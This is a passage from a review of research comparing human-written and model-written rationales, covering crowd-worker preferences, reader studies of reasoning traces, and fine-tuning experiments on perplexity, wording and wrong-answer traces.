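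Wiegreffe and colleagues collected about 19,000 yes-or-no judgments per task on whether an explanation was acceptable, and trained the filter, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict them. For 82.0% of the CommonsenseQA test questions, at least one of GPT-3's five explanations was acceptable to all three workers. The filter picked such an explanation for 59.9% of the questions, compared with 52.0% for a simpler rule that picked the text to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability.

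The filter learned from crowd workers' ratings, and crowd workers also judged the explanations it chose. Part of the increase on ECQA from 45.7% to 70.1% may therefore reflect a closer match to their taste. Versions of the filter given explanations without the questions still chose an acceptable explanation for 47–50% of the questions, compared with 30.6% for random selection, so surface features of the text apparently account for much of what workers accept.

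The workers also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.05 for the filtered ECQA comparison. With about 750 judgments, the overall lean towards GPT-3 is unlikely to be luck, but the experiment provides very little evidence about which explanation is better in any single pair.

### A newer model and harder requirements

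GPT-3's explanations only had to support the right answer, while ECQA's also give reasons against the wrong ones. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) required GPT-3.5 to do both, giving it examples they had written and relevant facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For each of 250 questions, three crowd workers then compared GPT-3.5's rationale with ECQA's.

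Mishra and colleagues report that workers preferred the model's rationale 67.2% of the time and the crowd-written one 37.8%. These figures add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong, but the model won most of the comparisons on either figure. They contrast this with GPT-3's 45.7% against ECQA. The model, the supplied facts and the required content all differed between the two comparisons, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

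Workers also rated both rationales on seven-point scales. The model's rationales scored higher for new information, sufficiency and convincing reasons against the wrong options. The two sources scored about the same on factual accuracy and ease of understanding. Workers found the model's text more redundant, but this hardly affected their choice, as the correlation between its conciseness and their preference for it was only 0.08.

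### Rationales for wrong answers

Both teams had crowd workers compare only rationales for correct answers. In practice, a model may also generate fluent rationales for wrong answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3's explanations were about as good for answers it had not chosen as for those it had chosen.

Mishra and colleagues studied the effect on trust with a separate group of 22 staff members at an industrial research lab. Each participant answered 15 questions. After each one, they saw a system's answer with GPT-3.5's rationale for it, and rated the rationale from 1 (actively misleading) to 7 (helpful). The system was right about 66% of the time for 11 participants and about 90% of the time for the other 11.

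Participants with the less accurate system rated its rationales lower, even when they agreed with its answer. They also reported less confidence in the rationales. The study suggests that readers judge a rationale partly by their experience with earlier ones, so ratings collected only on correct answers are probably too favourable for a system that makes mistakes. None of the crowd workers took part, so the result doesn't mean that they changed their minds. Nobody rated human-written rationales under the same conditions either, and people might lose trust just as quickly in a person who defended wrong answers.

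As a safeguard, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times and withheld the rationale if the majority disagreed with the system. This caught 187 of 321 wrong answers on CommonsenseQA and 110 of 155 on a set of elementary science questions. It would also withhold the rationale for a right answer whenever GPT-3.5 got the question wrong.

### Preferred and useful

People can like a rationale that doesn't help them. Joshi and colleagues had five crowd workers answer each question before and after seeing a rationale, and counted the majority answer. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions.

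| Result | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: a wrong answer became right | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful: the second answer was wrong | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Undetermined: both answers were right | 47.2% | 29.9% |

Rates of useful rationales were low partly because readers often needed no help. On StrategyQA, the first answer was wrong for at most 52.8% of the rationales (17.8% plus 35.0%), so at least a third of the wrong answers became right. On OBQA, at least 22% of wrong answers did. But some readers may have changed their answers because of second thoughts rather than the rationale, and changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right. A control group that answered twice without a rationale would show how often this happens.

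Some "not useful" rationales led readers to abandon a correct answer. For the question of whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, the correct answer is no. The model's rationale was fluent and on topic, but it supported the wrong answer with the claims that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and had a reputation for being a good friend.

Unlike GPT-3 in the 2021 comparison, these models explained their own answers, which were often wrong. The most accurate model did not write the most useful rationales. T5-Large answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-3, but T5-Large's rationales were useful 15.1% of the time, compared with 20.3% for GPT-3's. T5-Large's rationales also left readers with a wrong answer more often, 44.1% of the time compared with 25.8%.

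Joshi and colleagues included human-written rationales only in the part of the study that used follow-up questions. For example, one original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. Its rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres, and the follow-up is whether the Kremlin is bigger. Human-written rationales improved readers' accuracy the most on every type of follow-up. However, they support the correct answer, while many of the models' rationales supported a wrong one. The gap therefore reflects both the quality of the explanation and the accuracy of the answer.

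The team also tried to train T5-Large to write more useful rationales. Because testing every rationale on people would cost too much, they rewarded the model when a rationale helped another language model answer the follow-up questions. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share of "not useful" ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. T5-Large's own accuracy fell by two points.

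### When the reader is a classifier

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, measured how useful explanations are to another model. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model, received a question, one answer option and an explanation, and predicted whether the option was right. The explanations came from ECQA or from one of two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and the other also trained to judge the answer option. Three of the researchers rated 200 samples from each dataset.

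| Explanation given to the classifier | Rated valid | Classifier's accuracy on ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, explanations and judgments | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| Crowd-written | 49.0% | 94.5% |

The raters accepted the reasoning of the first GPT-2 version almost three times as often as that of the second, but the classifier did equally well with either. Kunz and colleagues suggest that invented details can give the classifier useful hints. In one question, an archaeologist sees artifacts that he knows are fake, and the classifier has to judge whether he would feel "painful memories". The first version generated the statement that painful memories are not a feeling, which is reasonable but adds little. The second generated an irrelevant sentence about a person "in fear of being embarrassed", which might still direct the classifier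 towards other emotions.

The bottom row is an exception to the claim in the paper's title. Crowd-written explanations had the best ratings and also helped the classifier most, so ratings did reflect usefulness when people were compared with models. Answer leakage probably explains much of this result. Kunz and colleagues found that many ECQA explanations just state that an option is not correct, which gives a classifier all the information it needs.

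The raters' standard was also unreliable. They judged fewer than half of the crowd-written explanations valid, and their agreement on these was low (α = 0.18). This was partly because they saw the argument against each option separately. Many "wrong" options in ECQA are only less likely than the right one, which is hard to explain without mentioning the right one.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found a similar gap between ratings and usefulness when a clinical expert rated model-generated rationales about the risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Average scores for logic, biomedical accuracy, relevance and fidelity to the patient's record ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of ten. Yet training a model to write such rationales before predicting made its predictions worse.

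### What sways raters

An overall preference does not show what a reader liked about a response. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to infer this from choices people had already made between two models' responses. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and 80 from MT-Bench, a smaller set.

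Three language models scored each response for 12 attributes. Li and colleagues then trained a program to predict the human choice from these scores, and used SHAP to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors across datasets and scoring models. Since models wrote all the responses, the study doesn't show whether human-written rationales have more of the qualities readers prefer.

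Correct explanations usually sound plausible too, so the analysis cannot cleanly separate correctness from plausibility. Conciseness had no consistent effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, it counted against responses on Chatbot Arena but in their favour on MT-Bench. The scoring models' biases could also affect these results.

The crowd comparisons offer more direct evidence about fluency. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers rate explanations one at a time, acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). GPT-3's explanations were more grammatical than the crowd-written ones, though those in ECQA contained more new information. Such ratings therefore favor a fluent model over a crowdworker writing quickly, even if the worker's reasons are better.

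Length is harder to assess because a longer rationale may contain more reasons as well as more padding. One approach is to estimate what readers would choose if both texts were equally long. Let P be the probability that a reader prefers the model's rationale:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × log(model's length / human's length)

When the two rationales are equal in length, the last term is zero and b₀ measures readers' remaining preference between the sources. If b₀ is near zero, they have no such preference. But if every model rationale is longer than its human counterpart, the data contain no pairs of equal length, and b₀ is only an extrapolation. It is safer to set a length limit for both sources before collecting the rationales.

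### Traces that train well and read badly

The experiment by Bhambri and colleagues shows that extra length does not always please readers. No person wrote any of the texts, so it doesn't compare humans with models.

The questions about overlapping dates come from a dataset called CoTemp QA. In one, a list of facts includes that Morus Hasratyan worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university. Bhambri and colleagues prepared four kinds of trace for such questions:

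- **R1 traces:** the long reasoning that DeepSeek R1 wrote before a correct answer.
- **Summaries:** GPT-4o-mini's condensed versions of the R1 traces, in fewer than 100 words.
- **Explanations:** GPT-4o-mini's accounts of the reasoning, written with the R1 trace and the correct answer in view.
- **Rule-built traces:** a program's statement of how the dates relate, followed by the fact that answers the question.

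They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind. All except Qwen3-8B reached their best accuracy with R1 traces.

The reader study recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and had four groups of 25. Each group read only one kind of trace, and all groups saw the same five questions. After each trace, participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated their workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), using questions from NASA's Task Load Index.

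| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
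| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Participants rated the comprehensibility of the R1 traces slightly above the middle of the scale, but found them hard and frustrating to read. The summaries removed most of this difficulty and frustration, so the problem probably came more from R1's long-winded presentation than from its line of reasoning.

Participants in this between-groups design each saw only one kind of trace, so nobody could rate an R1 trace lower because it looked long beside a summary. The ratings show how people respond to each kind on its own, but not which one they would choose if they saw several. The comparison also depends on the groups being alike. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, report that the groups had similar ages and levels of education,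 which makes it less likely that the ratings differed because of who was in each group.

Having 25 people per group helps even out differences between readers, but not between questions. There are only five examples of each kind of trace, so one unusually tangled R1 trace would affect all 25 readers. The questions were also simple enough for anyone to answer. A mathematician reading a difficult proof might welcome steps that a casual reader finds tedious.

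The published statistics contain some slips. Bhambri and colleagues call the ratings medians, but the median of whole-number ratings must be a whole number or end in .5, so the figures are probably means. They also report no significant difference in mental demand between R1 traces (4.65) and explanations (2.92), which is surprising for such a large gap between groups of 25. R1 traces still come last on all six statements, by at least 0.8 points, so the main finding probably holds.

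### Against experts

Experts may explain less than crowd workers or models do because they write for colleagues. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of diagnoses in emergency departments, includes a clinician's rationale and a model's for the same patient, both of which reach the correct diagnosis. The clinician uses far fewer words to compare the patient's condition with its baseline, raise a competing concern and recommend the next test. The model was given the correct diagnosis and wrote a confident justification of it. A rater who values completeness might prefer the model's text, but a doctor deciding what to do next would probably find the clinician's more useful.

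Experts can evaluate rationales as well as write them, and they can judge the writing separately from the medical reasoning if the rating form has a question for each instead of a single question about overall preference. Ajmal M. and colleagues had physicians score models' diagnostic reasoning on seven qualities, each from 0 to 1. After the researchers removed the main clues from the cases, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication, but its score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.453.

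The largest comparison with expert writers comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped develop it. They wrote criteria for what a good response should contain, and GPT-4.1 grades each response against them. Some physicians also wrote responses without AI, and these scored lower than the most advanced models' responses.

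This comparison concerns answers to health questions, not rationales for a known answer, and the scores do not come from readers choosing between two texts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* explains that the scoring covers completeness and communication as well as accuracy. A doctor who gives sound advice in three sentences can therefore lose points for omissions, so the physicians' low scores are weak evidence that their medical judgment was worse.

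GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as often as physicians agreed with one another, which supports its use as a grader. But GPT-4.1 was also one of the models that outscored the physicians, so it graded its own responses. Blind grading by physicians would be a fairer test of whether the models did better.

A 2026 benchmark built from physicians' use of ChatGPT for Clinicians sets a more demanding human baseline. A physician with relevant specialist training writes each baseline response without AI, but with internet access and no time limit. Haste and lack of subject knowledge should therefore explain less of any gap between human and model responses.

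### Against experts helped by a model

HealthBench's physicians also edited responses that models had drafted. The Decoder reports that, with models from September 2024, the edited responses scored higher than the drafts, and responses that physicians wrote without a draft scored lowest.

Editing may have helped because a model can quickly produce a response that covers most of the criteria, and a physician can then correct its errors and add what it missed. If so, a dataset builder who compares only experts' unaided rationales with a model's would overlook the best option, a model's rationale edited by an expert.

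The advantage of editing can shrink as models improve. By April 2025, unedited responses from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those of physicians. A physician can add little to a draft that already meets nearly every criterion, and may lower its score by cutting material that earns points. Expert editing therefore has to be tested with the current model to see whether it is still worth paying for. For reference rationales, the test has to cover the soundness of the steps as well as the overall score.

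## Training experiments that compare human and model reasoning

In a training experiment, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different rationales for the same questions, then test each copy on new questions. Most of the experiments below use mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Nearly all count only right answers, so they show which rationales improve a model's answers but not which improve its explanations. The distinction matters because in the study by Bhambri and colleagues, the traces that worked best for training most models were the ones readers found hardest to follow.

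### Commonsense questions in 2022

Sun and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model, to answer CommonsenseQA questions. They supplied rationales as input, not as text to reproduce. A baseline model learned to answer from the question and options alone. Other models also received crowd-written rationales for 5% to 100% of the training questions. At test time, every question came with a rationale.

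To separate real help from answer leakage, Sun and colleagues split the CoS-E test questions by the type of rationale that came with them:

| Type of test rationale | Questions | Baseline model | Model trained with 5% of the rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer, adds no knowledge | 547 | 46.8% | 89.0% |
| Leaks the answer, adds knowledge | 82 | 46.3% | 87.4% |
| Adds knowledge without leaking | 59 | 40.7% | 59.9% |
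| Does neither | 533 | 46.0% | 54.7% |

Rationales that leaked the answer produced the largest gains. For rationales that add knowledge without leaking the answer, Sun and colleagues report a relative improvement of 47%, from 40.7% to 59.9% accuracy. The absolute gain is 19 percentage points, or about 11 more right answers on 59 questions.

Even that figure is probably too high. The 40.7% that Sun and colleagues describe as accuracy without rationales appears to have been measured with rationales in the input. The four baseline figures average 46.1%, which matches the baseline model's score with rationales. Without them, it scored 57.0%. The model had never seen rationales in training, and the extra text lowered its accuracy, so some of the gain comes from getting used to longer inputs. Accuracy rose by 9 points even in the last row, where the rationales contain nothing useful. Subtracting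 those 9 points leaves a gain of about 10 points, or six questions, for the background knowledge.

The trained models also came to depend on rationales. When Sun and colleagues withheld the rationales at test time, the model trained with 5% of the CoS-E rationales scored 53.8% and the one trained with all of them scored 48.2%, both below the baseline's 57.0%.

ECQA's rationales always begin with the right option, so Sun and colleagues tested how much a model gains from that pattern. A model trained with 5% of the rationales in their original order scored 93.9% when the test rationales kept that order and 76.7% when their sentences were shuffled. When the training rationales were shuffled too, the score on shuffled test rationales rose to 86.4%, compared with 55.0% for the baseline. Sun and colleagues describe this 57% improvement over the baseline as controlling for leakage, but the shuffled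 rationales still leak the answer.

QuaRTz, a set of questions about how quantities relate, allows a cleaner test because the knowledge supplied with each question was written so that it does not reveal the answer. For example, a question about whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks comes with the statement that, of two equal volumes, the one made of the denser material weighs more. Without such statements, the baseline scored 70.9%. Training with 5% of the statements gave 67.9%, and training with all of them gave 81.5%. Human-written knowledge can therefore help even when it does not reveal the answer, but on this dataset 5% of it was not enough.

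Sun and colleagues also trained a T5 model on the crowd-written rationales and used it to generate new ones. Models given T5's rationales in both training and testing scored about 45%, compared with 57.0% for models given no rationales. The low scores were mostly due to the rationales used in testing, since a model trained with 5% of T5's ECQA-style rationales reached 79.3% when tested with crowd-written ones.

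The likely reason is that T5 wrote its rationales without seeing the correct answer, while the crowd workers could see it. T5-base answers only 57% of these questions correctly, so many of its rationales probably supported a wrong option. The experiment shows that people with the answer wrote more helpful rationales than a weak model without it, but it provides little evidence about how a stronger model would do.

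### Familiar wording

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) collected responses from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training questions from five datasets that already had human-written solutions or rationales. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on either the human texts or one of the model-written sets, using at most 1,000 examples each time. Training on the model-written texts gave higher accuracy on the same kind of question in 19 of 20 comparisons. In the exception, Llama scored 14.6% on a set of programming tasks after training on human code and 14.0% after training on Claude's.

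Before fine-tuning, Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on human solutions raised its score to 43.4%, while GPT-4's solutions raised it to 59.7%. Training on human rationales could also damage other abilities. Mistral's GSM8K score fell to 25.8% after training on ECQA's crowd-written rationales, but rose to 46.2% after training on GPT-4's rationales for the same ECQA questions.

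More detail can make a training text worse. Ren and colleagues tested the common explanation that models write out more detail than people do. They asked GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step solutions to algebra problems from the MATH benchmark. These solutions averaged 452 tokens instead of 329, and Mistral's accuracy after training fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

Their own explanation is a mismatch in style. They found that both Mistral and Llama assigned lower perplexity to model-written responses than to human ones. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose the stored rationale for the jar question ends with "So mass stays constant", and another writer's version ends with "Ergo mass stays constant". The model being trained assigns "So" a probability of 0.5 and "Ergo" a probability of 0.02. The other three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 in both versions.

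| Sentence | Probability of all four words | Perplexity | First word's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| So mass stays constant | 0.16 | 0.16^(−1/4) = 1.58 | 38% |
| Ergo mass stays constant | 0.0064 | 0.0064^(−1/4) = 3.54 | 77% |

The two sentences make the same claim. But in the second, more than three-quarters of the loss comes from the word "Ergo", which has nothing to do with the physics, so training on that sentence mainly teaches the model to write that word.

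High perplexity isn't always a sign of wasted effort, because it can result from either an unfamiliar idea or an unfamiliar wording of a familiar one, and the score is the same kind of number in both cases. If the model would have overlooked that the jar is sealed, the words "the jar is sealed" are improbable, but they are exactly what it needs to learn.

Ren and colleagues therefore kept the ideas constant and varied the wording. They had GPT-4 or Claude answer each question and then paraphrase the answer, and built one training set with lower perplexity and one with higher. The lower-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, although in one the difference was only 0.1 points. For Mistral on MATH algebra, training on GPT-4's answers (perplexity 2.10) gave 30.3% accuracy, while training on the paraphrases (perplexity 4.66) gave 23.1%. Some of this difference may come from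 forced paraphrases being less clear, but the pattern held across three subjects and two models.

### Separating the wording from the reasoning

Ren and colleagues also had Mistral restate human rationales in its own style, and had it write rationales from scratch. Putting these results beside the earlier ones gives a rough idea of how much depends on the wording and how much on who did the reasoning:

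| Who supplied the reasoning | Who worded it | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| People | Mistral | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, higher perplexity | 54.7% | 23.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, lower perplexity | 60.0% | 30.3% | 72.2% |

All figures are Mistral's accuracy after training. On GSM8K, rewording the human solutions added 7.6 points, even though Ren and colleagues had to discard the roughly one quarter that Mistral spoiled. The drop on MATH algebra is misleading because only 24% of the reworded solutions were kept. Training on the human originals for the same problems gave 17.4%, so rewording helped there too. On ECQA, the one-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 test questions.

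In the ECQA column, training Mistral on its own rationales gave an accuracy almost 10 points lower than training it on crowd-written ones. Mistral's own rationales should be the most familiar to it, but that did not make up for their poor content. Ren and colleagues kept only those that reached the right answer, but when they read them, they found that many did not use sound reasoning, which is common when rationales for multiple-choice questions are checked only by their answers.

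To get correct answers in wording familiar to Mistral, Ren and colleagues had Mistral answer each question and GPT-4 correct the answer with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own and had a lower average perplexity (2.47 versus 3.81). Compared with training on GPT-4's own answers, training on the corrected ones gave Mistral better results on MATH algebra and one programming set, worse results on GSM8K and ECQA, and equal results on the other programming set. Mistral is a small model and a much weaker writer than GPT-4, so these comparable results are good evidence that familiar wording is useful.

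### Wrong answers as training data

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested in *Shape of Thought* whether the stored answer has to be right. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, attempt each training problem 64 times, then picked one trace with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, where both existed. They fine-tuned smaller models on the human solutions, the right-answer traces or the wrong-answer traces.

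The table gives the best test accuracy each model reached during training and, for comparison, the accuracy of the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test and model | Untrained, four examples | Human solutions | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
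| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 56% | 52% | 53% |

Gemma and Llama did better when trained on reasoning traces that all ended in a wrong answer than when trained on correct human solutions. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, all three models did better when trained on faulty programs from Gemma-2-27B than on human-written ones.

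A wrong final answer can follow mostly correct work. In one problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, then one bag tears and loses half its sugar. In its first three steps, the model correctly calculates 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 kilos left in the torn bag. In the fourth, it counts the three undamaged bags as 3 kilos each and gets 12 kilos left instead of 21. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 wrong-answer traces from two models and found only minor problems in 13.

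To find out how much error a model tolerates, they had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were wrong throughout. One problem says that 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons and asks how many lemons 4 gallons take. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. Chandra and colleagues mixed such solutions into the right-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture:

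| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

When a quarter of the solutions were flawed, the model did about as well as it did with human solutions (17%). When all of them were flawed, it scored below the 12% it had reached before training with no examples in the prompt. Yet the fully flawed set was far more familiar to the model than the human one. The model's loss at the start of training was 0.59 on the flawed solutions, compared with 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the right-answer traces. Familiar text is easier for the model to learn, whether or not the reasoning in it is sound.

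Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 50, 42, 63 and 86 can make 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. Models trained on traces with right answers solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles, while those trained on traces with wrong answers solved 16% to 21%. Countdown has no human solutions, so these results don't show how training on them would compare.

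Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human MATH solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, above the 34% that Gemma-2-9B reached with right-answer traces. The paraphrases kept the human solvers' reasoning, so the wording or layout of the original solutions must have limited the models' accuracy.

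Perplexity is a less certain explanation for the gain. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, perplexity had to be more than twice as high to reduce accuracy by 7 points. The layout may have contributed. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with the exact answer sentence that the test prompt specifies, and the human original does not.

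### How far the results support the conclusion

*Shape of Thought* concludes that closeness to a model's own style can matter at least as much as correctness. The experiments support a weaker version of this claim.

First, the traces came from a model with 27 billion parameters, so they may contain better explanations as well as more familiar wording. Chandra and colleagues partly controlled for this on MATH by training models on their own traces. With its own right-answer traces, Gemma-2-2B scored 19% and Llama scored 23%, both better than with human solutions. Gemma's traces covered only the 1,295 problems it could solve, while the human set covered 7,500. This is some of the study's best evidence that familiar wording helps. But with its own wrong-answer traces, Gemma scored 15%, below the 17% for human solutions. For Gemma, the advantage of wrong-answer traces therefore depended on a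 stronger model writing them.

The GSM8K comparison is also small. Gemma-2-27B rarely failed these problems, so Chandra and colleagues found only 594 problems with a wrong-answer trace and cut the other two sets to the same size. GSM8K has 7,473 human solutions, and a model trained on all of them might adapt to their style, which could shrink the gap.

The scores in the table are the best that each model reached on the test questions at any point in training. A developer could not pick that point without seeing the test answers. Using average scores instead makes little difference on GSM8K, where Gemma's and Llama's averages show the same large gaps, but it changes the result for Llama on MATH, where the average was 17% with human solutions, 18% with right-answer traces and 15% with wrong-answer traces.

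Chandra and colleagues repeated the Gemma-2-2B experiment on MATH five times with different random seeds. The best scores averaged 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong-answer traces and 22.3% for right-answer traces. They varied little between runs, so the order does not depend on a single training run. However, every run used the same 500 test questions, and the gap of about 2 points between human solutions and wrong-answer traces is only about 10 questions.

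Finally, training on the human solutions was a weak baseline. On MATH, Gemma and Llama did no better after this training than they did before it with four examples in the prompt. Both are base models, which have not learned to follow instructions, and without examples Llama answered only 4% of the GSM8K problems correctly. Much of the effect of training was probably to get the models to write complete solutions in a form that the scoring program could read. GSM8K's human solutions contain calculator markup in the middle of sentences, so model-written traces may have led to better results partly because they showed the expected format more clearly.

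The Qwen results fit this interpretation. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 53% of the MATH problems correctly without examples or training, so it had little to learn about format. Human solutions raised its score to 56% at best, and none of the model-written sets did better.

### Fifty problems, four human versions

The human solutions in GSM8K and MATH are short, and nobody wrote them to demonstrate how to search for an answer. The Nvidia team behind *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* tried to give people a better chance. They recruited former mathematics competitors, who were by then students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 competition-level problems and describe their thinking in detail. The resulting dataset, Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning, contains four versions of each solution:

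1. The first version is a full solution with the solver's thoughts.
2. The second adds headings for each phase, including "But wait..." where the solver hits an obstacle.
3. The third adds a section that tries special cases or a much simpler problem first.
4. The fourth puts the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them.

The team fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem. First-try accuracy is the share of all attempts that are correct. Majority accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct.

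| Training text | Examples | First-try accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Solutions from an ordinary model | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning traces with right answers | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning traces with wrong answers | 50 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

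The reasoning traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. Training on just 20 of them gave a first-try accuracy of 17.1%. None of the human versions did much better than the untrained base model, which scored 5.4% with 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the human solutions averaged about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and the traces about 3,400.

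According to the Nvidia team, people write up their reasoning after they have solved the problem. A model might find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows the triangle is equilateral tends to say so first and give the reasons afterwards. The reader sees a sound argument but not how anyone found it, and a model trained on such texts gets little practice in searching for a solution.

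The team wrote version 4 to correct this, but its first-try accuracy was below that of versions 1 and 2 and barely above that of version 3. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because rearranging a finished argument into the order of discovery does not restore the failed attempts and half-formed ideas that the solver has forgotten or left out. Training on transcripts of people thinking aloud would be a more direct test.

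The team also suggests that the solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them. The two accuracy figures give this some support. The model trained on version 1 had about the same majority accuracy as the one trained on an ordinary model's solutions, but less than half the first-try accuracy, so it could often find the right answer but gave it less consistently. Having a model edit version 4 raised first-try accuracy to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another, which the team attributes to a more consistent structure.

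Phrases typical of reasoning traces, such as "But wait...", made little difference. Adding them to the human solutions didn't help, and removing them from QwQ's traces lowered accuracy only from 19.3% to 18.7%. The trained model's familiarity with the text may matter more, because it belongs to the same Qwen family as QwQ, but the team does not report the perplexity of either the human solutions or QwQ's traces. The experiment also used only 50 problems, and its result depended on model size. Training Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on QwQ's traces did not clearly improve either model over its baseline.

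### A larger test of correctness

The Nvidia result with wrong answers rests on 50 traces, but a much larger experiment reached a similar result. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, then trained four models separately on each group.

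Across five mathematics tests, models trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces. That figure includes what the models could do before training, so Yu and colleagues also calculate how much of the improvement remains:

share of the gain kept = (accuracy after wrong traces − accuracy before training) ÷ (accuracy after right traces − accuracy before training)

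Overall, training with wrong answers produced 94.7% of the gain from training with right answers, but this share varied between models. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with right answers and 43.2% with wrong ones, so it kept the entire gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with right answers and 26.7% with wrong ones, so it kept 79%.

The models did not simply memorise the mistakes. On the training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 23.3 points after training on right-answer traces and by 21.5 points after training on wrong-answer traces. Yu and colleagues conclude that the traces mainly teach a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end. They found further support for this in larger models, which improved about as much when trained only on problems they could already solve as when trained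 on a random selection.

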